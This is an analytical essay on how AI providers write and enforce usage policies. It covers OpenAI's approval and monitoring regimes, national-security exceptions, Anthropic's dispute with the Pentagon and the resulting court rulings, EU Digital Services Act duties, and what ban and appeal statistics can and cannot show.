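A provider can check a use before it starts or monitor it afterwards. OpenAI's changelog records a move from checking beforehand to monitoring afterwards, and then a partial move back.

In 2021 developers had to submit their applications to OpenAI and wait for approval. The company's guidelines listed uses that it almost always approved and uses that it didn't allow, such as generators of tweets and Instagram posts. In March 2021 it added detailed requirements for deciding case by case. It revised the document nine times between February 2021 and November 2022, but only five times in the four years after that. One likely reason is that each application could raise a question the guidelines hadn't settled, so OpenAI kept adding rules as it reviewed them individually.

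OpenAI ended prior approval in two steps. From October 25, 2022, developers still had to submit an application but could launch without waiting, as long as they complied with the policies. Two weeks later, OpenAI dropped registration and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring. It released ChatGPT three weeks after that, and nobody could have reviewed the public's uses of it in advance.

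Even if only developers are reviewed individually, waits keep growing when applications arrive faster than the team can review them. If a team can review 40 applications a day and receives 50, the backlog grows by 10 a day. After 100 working days, a new applicant has 1,000 others ahead of her and waits 25 working days.

OpenAI's policy again requires approval for a few uses. The October 2025 version required prior review for national security and intelligence purposes. The November 2026 version adds law enforcement, and a separate clause requires approval for "model-access intermediary" platforms, which let other people use OpenAI's models directly.

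| Regime | Speed | Predictability for the developer | OpenAI's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch, until October 2022 | Slow for everyone | Low before the answer, high after it | Sees every plan, but not what the product later becomes |
| Submission without waiting, October to November 2022 | Fast | Low, since approval may never come | Knows who is building what, but can't stop a launch |
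| Monitoring, since November 2022 | Fast | Depends on how clear the policy is | Sees what people do, but only after they start and only where it has access |
| Monitoring, with approval for a few uses | Slow for those uses | High if developers can tell which uses need approval | Can refuse a risky use before it starts, and set conditions |

Approval removes most of the guesswork in Calfee and Craswell's model, because the developer gets an answer before she launches. But the answer covers only the product she described, so she has to guess again when her customers find a new use for it.

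The new clauses seem to cover cases where monitoring works badly. When people reach OpenAI through an intermediary, thousands of users can look like one customer. A government agency may not let OpenAI see its conversations at all.

Developers may struggle to tell whether they need approval. OpenAI exempts an application that merely uses its models "to power its features or functionality", so a recipe app with a built-in assistant is exempt, while a website where subscribers choose among five companies' models is not. It is unclear whether a tutoring app that passes pupils' questions straight to ChatGPT is exempt. The clause on law enforcement is even broader. A police force clearly needs approval to use OpenAI's models to search for suspects, but on a literal reading, an officer who asks ChatGPT to shorten an appeal for witnesses might need it too. OpenAI could avoid many pointless requests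 for approval by excluding ordinary office work.

### Programs, partners and governments

Providers also grant exceptions in several forms, which differ in who can ask for one and what it changes.

| | Anthropic's verification programs | OpenAI's partner exceptions | Anthropic's government contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get one | Applicants in cybersecurity and the life sciences who meet a program's criteria | "Specific partners" | "Certain governmental customers" |
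| Test | Eligibility criteria for each program | Factors such as the partner, the use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments | Whether restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment" |
| What changes | How readily the safeguards block requests | Which restrictions apply, for one partner and one use | The restrictions in the customer's contract |

A program with set criteria comes closest to what Leventhal wanted. Like a rule, it suits requests that are numerous and similar. Applicants can find out beforehand whether to apply, and two similar firms should get the same answer.

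Anthropic's programs adjust the safeguards but don't suspend the policy. That is enough for a security tester, because the policy already permits authorized testing and she only needs Claude to stop blocking it. The hospital laboratory is worse off because the section on weapons has no exclusion for medical research. The Life Sciences Verification Program might get Claude to help, but the text would still seem to forbid the work. The laboratory would have to rely on the section's heading, which is about developing weapons. A sentence permitting medical research, like the one permitting authorized testing in the section on hacking, would remove the doubt.

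OpenAI can grant partner exceptions for requests that nobody foresaw, and each exception applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. The policy doesn't weight the factors, which was Diver's objection to lists of this kind. It also has no instructions for applying and no promise that OpenAI will explain a refusal, which favors large customers with a contact at the company.

OpenAI intends to make its decisions about security work more predictable over time. Its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* compares the process to a common law system, in which individual decisions build up a body of "case law". This is a good idea with a large gap, because OpenAI promises to share the precedents only within the company. Common law works because litigants can read earlier decisions. OpenAI's staff may well become more consistent, but applicants can't argue that their case resembles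 one OpenAI has already approved. The company could publish short, anonymous summaries that leave out secret information.

Government contracts can allow the largest exceptions. A military customer could do very little under Anthropic's standard text, which forbids battlefield management and software for weapons targeting. Anthropic can tailor those restrictions by contract to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities". The policy lists no restriction that Anthropic would refuse to remove.

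### From a ban to an approval

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed "military and warfare" among the activities it prohibited because of a high risk of physical harm. The company then removed those words, and *The Intercept* reported the deletion a few days later. OpenAI responded that it still prohibited weapons development and harming people, but some national security uses fitted its mission, such as its work with the Pentagon's research agency on tools to secure open-source software.

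The old wording depended mostly on who was using the model. Read literally, it applied to an army cook planning meals as well as a team choosing targets. But anyone could apply it, including a journalist who learned that OpenAI had signed a contract with an army. The new wording depended on what the user did, so it matched the risk of harm more closely. However, outsiders could no longer tell whether OpenAI was following its policy just from the existence of a contract.

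By October 2025, OpenAI had added the requirement that it approve military work. In under two years, such work had gone from forbidden, to permitted unless it harmed someone, to permitted if OpenAI agreed. Readers of the changelog would not have learned this, because its entries for January 2024 and October 2025 don't mention the military. A company should announce such a change in words its readers will recognize, even if it has good reasons for making it.

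### Anthropic's two conditions

According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its later lawsuit, the company began working with the Pentagon in 2024 and signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in 2025. It trained models, called Claude Gov, that were less likely to refuse classified material. A usage policy with a government addendum governed their use. The exception therefore involved both the policy and the models, since contractual permission is of little use if the model still refuses.

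The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the wording of Claude's terms of use. In September 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on a military platform called GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic offered to loosen its terms but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude made too many mistakes to be trusted with lethal force, and that the law did not yet account for what AI could do with vast amounts of data about citizens.

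In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language. Anthropic says he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to commandeer Claude if it refused. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which Anthropic says Congress designed for hostile saboteurs.

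Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the Pentagon's reasons, which came mainly from a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal, its ability to change the model's guardrails, and an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael thought this raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested the incident was a misunderstanding.

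Anthropic's brief says that once the Pentagon had deployed Claude through a partner's platform, the company could neither see how people used it nor enforce the usage policy. By this account, the two conditions were promises that Anthropic could not check, not the "operational veto" the Pentagon accused it of seeking. They would have restrained an official who took contracts seriously or who feared that a breach would come out later.

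Neither condition was precise. "Mass" surveillance might begin at a thousand people or a million. A missile that picks its own target inside an area a commander has chosen may or may not count as "autonomous warfare". The dispute was therefore partly about who would decide such cases, which mattered more because the conditions were vague. Under "all lawful uses", the Pentagon's lawyers would normally decide.

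### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's announcement. It published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added language on surveillance three days later.

| | Anthropic's conditions | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses allowed by a tailored usage policy | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols |
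| Weapons | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control" |
| Surveillance | No "mass surveillance of Americans" | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws |
| Checking compliance | No access once the military is using the model | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own classifiers, and cleared staff stay involved |

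OpenAI's weapons clause requires human control of a weapon only where the government's own rules already do. The contract cites a January 2023 Pentagon directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so the Pentagon can't loosen the clause by rewriting them.

The surveillance clause is better in some ways than Anthropic's condition. It drops the word "mass", so tracking a single American could violate it, and it expressly covers personal data the government buys from companies. But it applies only to "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. An agency that collects foreigners' messages and picks up thousands of Americans' messages in the process could say it didn't intend to. OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the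 NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

OpenAI accepted broader wording in exchange for more control over its safety systems. It says it keeps "full discretion" over these systems and can check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. This discretion in enforcement may restrain a customer more than a written rule if nobody can check compliance with the rule. But a classifier may not show whether a targeting list came from lawful intelligence, and its designers still have to decide what it should block, which will be only what the contract forbids if they follow the contract.

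OpenAI's July 2026 principles allow more than a reader might expect from its February promise that nobody would use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". OpenAI doesn't rule out targeting, and it says that proper human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must instead make informed decisions about the conditions of use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration. OpenAI says the two documents are consistent. They can be if a weapon that chooses targets within limits set by a person isn't "autonomous", but the February promise would then allow much of what people fear from autonomous weapons.

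### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth had issued designations against Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked one of the designations on August 27, 2026, as MeriTalk reported. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier lawfully.

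On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under this reading, someone who might manipulate a product to deny its use is a risk, even with good intentions. Anthropic had pointed out that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The judges answered that the company shapes the model's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. On free speech, they found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

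The two rulings reached different outcomes but don't directly conflict. Lin was applying a statute that defines a supply-chain risk more narrowly, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under it.

Judge Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at subversive and deceptive acts, because the words around "manipulate" include "sabotage". She thought it didn't cover a contractor who openly enforces the limits in its contract. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is persuasive because every AI company shapes its models through training. OpenAI keeps control of its safety systems, which seems to fit the majority's definition at least as well as anything Anthropic did, so OpenAI's position depends largely on the Pentagon's continued trust.

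On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open that month, and the September ruling stood.

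### Who should have the last word

The government's central argument is that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote this after an earlier ruling in the government's favor, MeriTalk reported. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a commander can't stop an operation to ask a supplier what "autonomous" means. Another, more practical worry is depending on a product that its maker can change. At the oral argument in May, Judge Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

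This is a strong case against letting a company approve individual operations, but Anthropic says it never asked to do that. It is a weaker case for "all lawful uses", because the executive branch itself usually decides what is lawful for secret programs, and neither a court nor the public is likely to check that decision soon.

Anthropic argues that it can decide what to sell and the Pentagon can decide what to buy. It accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the handover. Its position on weapons rests on something a manufacturer does know, which is how often its product fails. That argument will weaken if models become reliable enough, so a condition tied to an agreed test would have expressed it better than a flat ban. The condition on surveillance rests instead on the view that Congress has left the law too weak. Many citizens may share that view,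 but nobody elected Anthropic to act on it. A company may still refuse to sell something on grounds of conscience, but the refusal becomes harder to defend as a private choice if only a few companies make comparable models and all of them insist on the same limits.

OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic and so had an interest in the outcome, has criticized both sides. It told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be labeled a risk. It also said that other laboratories had weakened their safeguards for security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, which it considered poor protection. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) argues that the most important questions should go through the democratic process and that companies should help inform the decisions, "not make them alone". OpenAI supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

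Legislation would answer the objections to both the Pentagon and its suppliers, because neither would be setting the limits of its own power. But Congress would face the same drafting problem. If it banned "mass" surveillance without defining "mass", officials and contractors would again argue about who decides what the word means. Until Congress acts, OpenAI is making many of these decisions itself, because its policy requires the company's approval for every national security use.

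A provider can at least publish the limits that no contract may remove. OpenAI does this in part: its usage policy bans mass domestic surveillance and evading legal oversight for all security customers. Anthropic defended two such limits despite serious consequences, yet its current policy doesn't identify them as limits that every government contract must keep. If it did, agencies would know before negotiating what they couldn't buy, and the public could tell when the company had changed its limits.

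## Reasons, appeals and what enforcement records show

Few users can negotiate an exception to a provider's policy. Most who dispute a policy do so after losing an account, when they want to know what they did wrong and how to get the decision changed. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles some of them to reasons and an appeal. Lawmakers wrote it mainly for companies that carry or store other people's material, such as social networks and online shops, so it only partly fits AI chatbots.

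### Terms, reasons and complaints

The adopted text of the Act, published by the Council of the European Union, puts heavier duties on companies that spread users' material to the public than on those that only store it.

| Article | Companies it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediary services, including search engines | State restrictions in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language" and enforce them objectively and proportionately |
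| 17 | Hosting services, which store users' material | Give specific reasons for removing a user's material or suspending an account because of it |
| 20 | Online platforms, which also make users' material public | Accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision |
| 21 | Online platforms | Deal in good faith with a certified outside body that the user chooses |

Article 14's language requirements can conflict. A definition of "weapons development" that settles nearly every case may be unambiguous but not plain, because it is too long for an ordinary user to follow. Diver treated these two qualities separately, as transparency and accessibility. The Act requires both but doesn't specify which takes priority. The law firm Freshfields finds the Article 14 requirements hard to tell apart, and notes that the Act doesn't address the consequences of breaking them. A user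 facing an unclear clause may have to rely on EU law about unfair contract terms.

Article 14 also covers only restrictions on information that users provide. A ban on uploading stolen customer records is clearly such a restriction. Anthropic's requirement that a qualified person review an insurance recommendation limits what a customer does with Claude's output, so the duty to write clearly may not apply to it.

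Companies must have due regard to users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms. *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* concludes that this duty could, in principle, make those rights apply in disputes between users and private platforms. If a reviewer read a vague ban on fake personas broadly enough to cover satire, the satirist might then argue that the reviewer gave too little weight to free expression.

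Article 17 matters most to someone who has just lost an account. Suppose a novelist in Dublin loses hers over a scene about a bomb. If she is told only that she "violated the usage policy", she has nothing to dispute. A better message would identify the scene, cite the ban on weapons development, explain why the reviewer didn't accept the scene as fiction, and state whether an automated system had found it. She could then reply with the rest of the chapter. If the provider had acted on suspicion alone, as Anthropic's policy allows, it would have to describe the facts behind the suspicion.

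It is uncertain whether the law requires that much detail. Article 17 requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". Lawmakers thus used a standard to demand precision, and Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the law gives no benchmark for it.

A platform that receives a well-founded complaint must reverse its decision without undue delay, and it can't rely only on automated systems to handle complaints. If it refuses to reverse the decision, the user can take the dispute to an outside body at little or no cost. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, but it doesn't have to follow that body's ruling.

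### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search features in the six months to September 30, 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections, minors and users' mental well-being.

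ChatGPT's designation as a search engine covers searching more clearly than chatting. In a local election, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the Act should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, but may not when the conversation turns to whom she should vote for. Stan also suggests that OpenAI might have preferred the platform label because it would have implied that ChatGPT's answers come from somebody else. Platforms have some protection from liability because their users supply the content.

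Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the DSA might still cover the chat function indirectly. A designated company must assess the risks of its service and of "related systems", and the model that generates ChatGPT's replies could count as one. Even so, a duty to assess those risks would not give users a right to appeal a ban.

The designation also requires OpenAI to publish a concise summary of its terms, and to publish the full terms in the official languages of every member state where it offers the service. Both could create new doubts about wording. A summary that reduces a 200-word clause on training models to one line will leave out most of what the clause specifies, and a translator may have to choose one meaning for a word that is vague in English. It would help if OpenAI stated which text prevails.

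The designation doesn't add a right to complain about bans, because Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms. Some parts of ChatGPT do resemble a platform, such as the public store where users can publish custom versions of the chatbot, called GPTs. If OpenAI removes a user's GPT from the store, that user has a fairly strong claim to a complaints process. A user who loses her account over a private chat has a weaker claim, because OpenAI stores her messages, which looks like hosting, but doesn't show them to the public.

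OpenAI's reporting doesn't draw this line clearly. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers the ordinary chat interface as well as search, GPTs and a developer forum. It says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but doesn't specify which. OpenAI's general page about moderation says only that the company "may" notify users of its reasons, though it must give them where Article 17 applies.

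Anthropic has fewer duties for now because, by its own calculation, its average number of monthly EU users in the six months to October 31, 2025 was "well below" the threshold for very large services. It also says that only some features of Claude.ai fall under the Act, and complains that the EU's reporting templates don't always suit such a service. The complaint is reasonable because the templates assume that a company moderates posts.

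A reporting channel can exist but work badly. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's EU form for reporting content. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and talked to ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small, and it covered reports of harmful answers rather than appeals from banned users.

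### Anthropic's four half-years

Anthropic publishes the most useful enforcement numbers of any AI provider. It reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The last three columns of this table are calculated from the company's rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate | Overturned bans as a share of all bans |
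|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each rose nearly eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, compared with the roughly 13,000 it would have reversed at the earlier overturn rate. That difference is too large to be explained by rounding or chance, so something about the bans, the people appealing or the reviews must have changed.

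Anthropic doesn't explain the cause. A single faulty detection system could have been responsible if it wrongly closed 29,000 accounts and all of their owners appealed successfully. Reviewers may also have become more willing to give people a second chance, or cleared a backlog of appeals from 2025. The overturn rate is the number of reversals in a half-year divided by the number of appeals in the same half-year, but some of those reversals may be for appeals filed earlier.

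New wording is unlikely to have caused the rise in the overturn rate, which had tripled months before Anthropic's latest usage policy took effect in November 2026. If the rate falls in 2027, crediting that policy would require ruling out a change in whatever raised the rate in 2026.

The ban totals are also hard to compare because the stated grounds for a ban changed. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of the usage policy. For the second half, Anthropic (2026) added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported regions. Anthropic may have started counting more kinds of bans, or only described the same kinds more fully. Either way, the latest total can include someone who broke no rule about misuse but used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

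Ban totals also count accounts rather than people. Anthropic attributed about 24,000 fake accounts to three Chinese laboratories, and closing them all would add that many bans to the total. The owners of fake accounts rarely have a reason to appeal, so banning many of these accounts lowers the share of bans that people appeal.

Anthropic breaks down its figures only for child safety, where it does so by detection method. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. A year earlier, it reported 613 pieces of content and described only the matching of known images, so part of the increase comes from the new detection method. The breakdown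 at least lets readers separate a change in the company's tools from a change in its users.

### From overturned bans to mistaken bans

Figures for early 2026 support very different estimates of how often Anthropic banned accounts by mistake. The company overturned 0.37% of its bans, which suggests that about 99.6% were correct. But it overturned 10.6% of the bans that people appealed, and if the other bans were mistaken just as often, it wrongly closed about 1.2 million accounts.

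The true number depends mainly on how many wrongly banned people appealed. If reviewers decided every appeal correctly, then:

mistaken bans = overturned bans / share of wrongly banned people who appealed

| Share of wrongly banned people who appealed | Mistaken bans | As a share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.74% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5%, the same as everyone else | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

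The truth probably lies between the extremes, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than people who broke the rules. Many innocent people still won't appeal, since someone who used a free account twice a month can switch to another service faster than they can write an appeal.

Even the extremes aren't firm limits, because reviewers don't decide every appeal correctly. They may uphold a mistaken ban, which would make the real number of mistaken bans higher, or restore an account that Anthropic was right to close, which would make it lower.

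### When a clearer clause looks worse

Even if Anthropic published its overturn rates for each clause, ranking the clauses by those rates would not reliably show which were badly worded. In a hypothetical example, a provider enforces an exact clause and a vague one equally well, and its reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Exact clause | Vague clause |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 10,000 | 10,000 |
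| Mistaken bans | 500 | 500 |
| Appeals from wrongly banned people | 300 (60% of them) | 200 (40%) |
| Appeals from rightly banned people | 190 (2% of them) | 950 (10%) |
| Overturn rate | 61% | 17% |

The exact clause has a much higher overturn rate, although the provider makes the same number of mistakes under both. Users can tell whether they broke an exact clause, so those with a good case tend to appeal and those without one mostly don't. Under the vague clause, users who broke it have more reason to appeal, while users who didn't may assume that the provider's interpretation will prevail and not appeal.

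Vagueness can also lower the overturn rate because a reviewer who hears an appeal about "needless" cruelty can nearly always find some basis for agreeing with the colleague who made the original decision. If the clause had instead prohibited sending 20 hostile messages in a row and the user had sent 12, the reviewer would have to reverse the ban. A low overturn rate may therefore mean that decisions are accurate, or that mistakes are hard to prove under a vague clause.

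### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI publishes no comparable worldwide figures. Its *Trust & transparency* page covers government requests for user data and reports about child abuse material, but not how many accounts the company banned, how many people appealed or how many won. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, more than eight times as many as Anthropic. The difference doesn't show which company is stricter, because the two have different numbers of users, receive different kinds of files and search those files with different tools.

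For the EU, OpenAI fills in standard spreadsheets that sort its actions by type of violation. This is closer to a breakdown by clause, but the cover letter explains several choices that affect the counts. OpenAI records a warning as a suspension of service, so a user who receives two warnings and then loses her account may appear as two suspensions and a termination. When OpenAI takes several actions over one piece of content, it counts each of them. It sorts outside reports by the category that the person reporting chose, even if its reviewers found a different violation. Dividing terminations by reports in each category could therefore give a meaningless result.

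In an earlier report, covering 2024, OpenAI wrote that all the moderation it did on its own initiative was under its terms and policies. It checks possible violations against those first and turns to the law only if someone has alleged that the content is illegal. An automated system tracks each account's violations and sends warnings. Human reviewers typically decide on the individual violations that can lead to termination, and a person reviews appeals.

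The Act also requires companies to publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are and how often they may make mistakes. OpenAI reported a 42% improvement in a test score for its moderation model. The score combines how many violations the model finds with how many of its flags are correct. Readers can't work out from this figure how many people lost an account by mistake, and the score may still be poor even after the improvement.

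### Reversals on older platforms

Social networks and online shops have much longer records of appeals. In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions, or 30% of the 165 million that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

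Platforms differ widely in how often they reverse their decisions after a complaint. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Overall, the platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome, but the rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints and no outcomes.

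Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the nearly tenfold gap between SHEIN's and YouTube's reversal rates. A SHEIN seller may get a listing back by correcting a label, which would count as a reversal even if SHEIN had been right to remove it. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in those six months, which probably discouraged some good complaints along with the bad ones. Such differences are also a reason not to praise Anthropic for its overturn rate of 10.6%. Closing a chatbot account is a different decision from removing a product picture, and the people affected have different reasons to object.

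### What happens before an outside body

Outside bodies are more independent, but their figures must be interpreted even more carefully. Maynard found that they ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided in the same half-year. He wondered whether this was because stronger cases reach them or because platforms judge their own decisions too generously.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests a simpler explanation. The Centre, one of these bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. In 72% of them, it ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't sent it the disputed content. When it saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Including the default decisions raises that to 88%, close to Maynard's figure.

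Disputes over suspended accounts were the worst case. More than 5,000 were eligible, but the Centre received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150, siding with the user in 35% of those. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, and sometimes sent only the text of the user's profile.

This problem would be harder for AI providers. The Centre asks for the last post that led to a suspension, but a provider may have closed an account over a pattern in hundreds of private conversations. An outside reviewer would need to see enough of them to judge the pattern, and the user would have to consent. A provider that recorded the decisive messages and the clause it applied at the time of the ban could at least send the reviewer something useful.

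The Centre also breaks down its decisions by policy area, which few AI providers do. This table gives the share of reviewed cases in which the Centre disagreed with the platform.

| Policy area | Platform had removed the content | Platform had left it up |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 65% of 100 cases | 0% of 19 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 48% of 229 | 61% of 18 |
| Hate speech | 45% of 77 | 70% of 1,433 |
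| Harassment and bullying | 43% of 40 | 37% of 79 |

A rule about restricted goods can usually name the goods, while harassment depends on context. For restricted goods, the Centre never disagreed when a platform had left something up, so the removal cases alone don't show that concrete rules lead to more mistakes. The pattern fits platforms removing posts about goods too readily, an enforcement problem that could occur under any wording. The cases also aren't a random sample, because three civil society organizations brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up, partly to document hate speech.

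An exact rule can make an enforcement mistake easy to show, even when it doesn't prevent the mistake. In one case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the photographer had blurred both nipples, as Meta's rules required. The photographer appealed, and the Centre could compare the picture with the rule. It recommended restoring the picture for adults, which Meta did.

Winning a dispute doesn't always help the user. In the 1,000 or so disputes from the three organizations, the Centre knew of only a handful in which the platform had carried out the Centre's decision. A figure for overturned decisions may therefore include rulings that changed nothing.

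### Reasons that name the whole rulebook

To learn whether vague clauses cause mistakes, a researcher needs to know which clause the company applied. The EU collects this information in a public database, where online platforms must submit their statements of reasons. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. In 99.8% of them, the platform relied on its own terms rather than the law.

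Many of the statements were nearly useless. Facebook gave the same ground for every breach of its terms, a violation of "sections 3.2 of our terms of service". Amazon cited one section of its agreement with sellers in 73% of its statements. Platforms can use up to 5,000 characters to describe the facts, but Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences, one for content and one for accounts. An optional field for a link to the relevant rule was empty 99.9% of the time.

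Facebook had published detailed guidelines since 2018, so its rules were far more precise than the reasons it gave for enforcing them. Someone who studied only the database would have thought that the company enforced a single vague clause. Google Shopping, by contrast, often named an exact ground, such as promotional text laid over a product image, but it described the facts with one standard paragraph in 99.5% of cases. A seller with 400 pictures would know which rule she had broken but might not know which picture broke it. AliExpress was more specific about both the rule and the facts. For example, it told a seller that the brand name selected for a product was wrong.

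Platforms must remove personal data from explanations before submitting them to the database, so users may have received fuller explanations than it contains. If they didn't, they missed the benefit found in the Reddit studies, where explanations were associated with fewer later removals.

The database's design encourages some of this vagueness. Platforms must assign each decision to one of 17 categories, including "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci and her coauthors noticed that this catch-all has subcategories for nudity, age restrictions and forbidden goods, which overlap with the specific categories. A company can accurately put any forbidden post in the catch-all, since every such post also violates the platform's terms.

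Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1, match 447 policy documents from 31 services to the categories. It used the catch-all for 21.4% of its labels, more than any other category, even though a model can't be sued over the label it chooses. This evidence is weak because the researchers checked the model against one person's labels for 75 passages, and only about 30% of the specific categories it assigned matched hers. They also describe Kaushal's 99.8% as the share of statements in the catch-all category, but it is the share that cited the platform's terms instead of the law. Their point about the overlapping categories doesn't depend on either number.

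They propose a second compulsory field for the kind of rule involved, such as a rule about harm or about who may hold an account. The same change to Anthropic's totals would let readers separate people banned for fraud from people banned for living in an unsupported country.

### Data that would test precision

To show whether it enforces precise clauses more accurately, a provider would need better categories and a record of the clause behind each ban, the version of its wording, any appeal and the reason for any reversal. A ban may be reversed because the first reviewer misread the clause or got the facts wrong, or because the provider received new information or decided to be lenient. Of these reasons, only a misreading is clear evidence against the wording. Article 15 of the Act requires companies to sort their own moderation decisions by type of violation, but it doesn't expressly require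 them to do the same for the decisions they reverse.

A provider can't calculate its error rate from appeals, however well it sorts them, because the people who appeal aren't typical of those it bans. Instead, it should have reviewers blindly recheck a random sample of all its bans. To find violations it missed, it also needs to check a sample of the accounts it left alone. Violations are rare among these, so it could sample more of the conversations that its classifiers scored as slightly suspicious, then adjust the results for the uneven sampling.

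Reviewers in such an audit would need to judge separately whether the user broke the clause as written and whether its drafters wanted to stop that conduct. A reviewer who enforced Anthropic's old ban on personalized vote targeting against a candidate's honest letters would have applied the text correctly, although Anthropic later decided to permit such letters. An audit that checked only the wording would make over-inclusive rules look better than they are.

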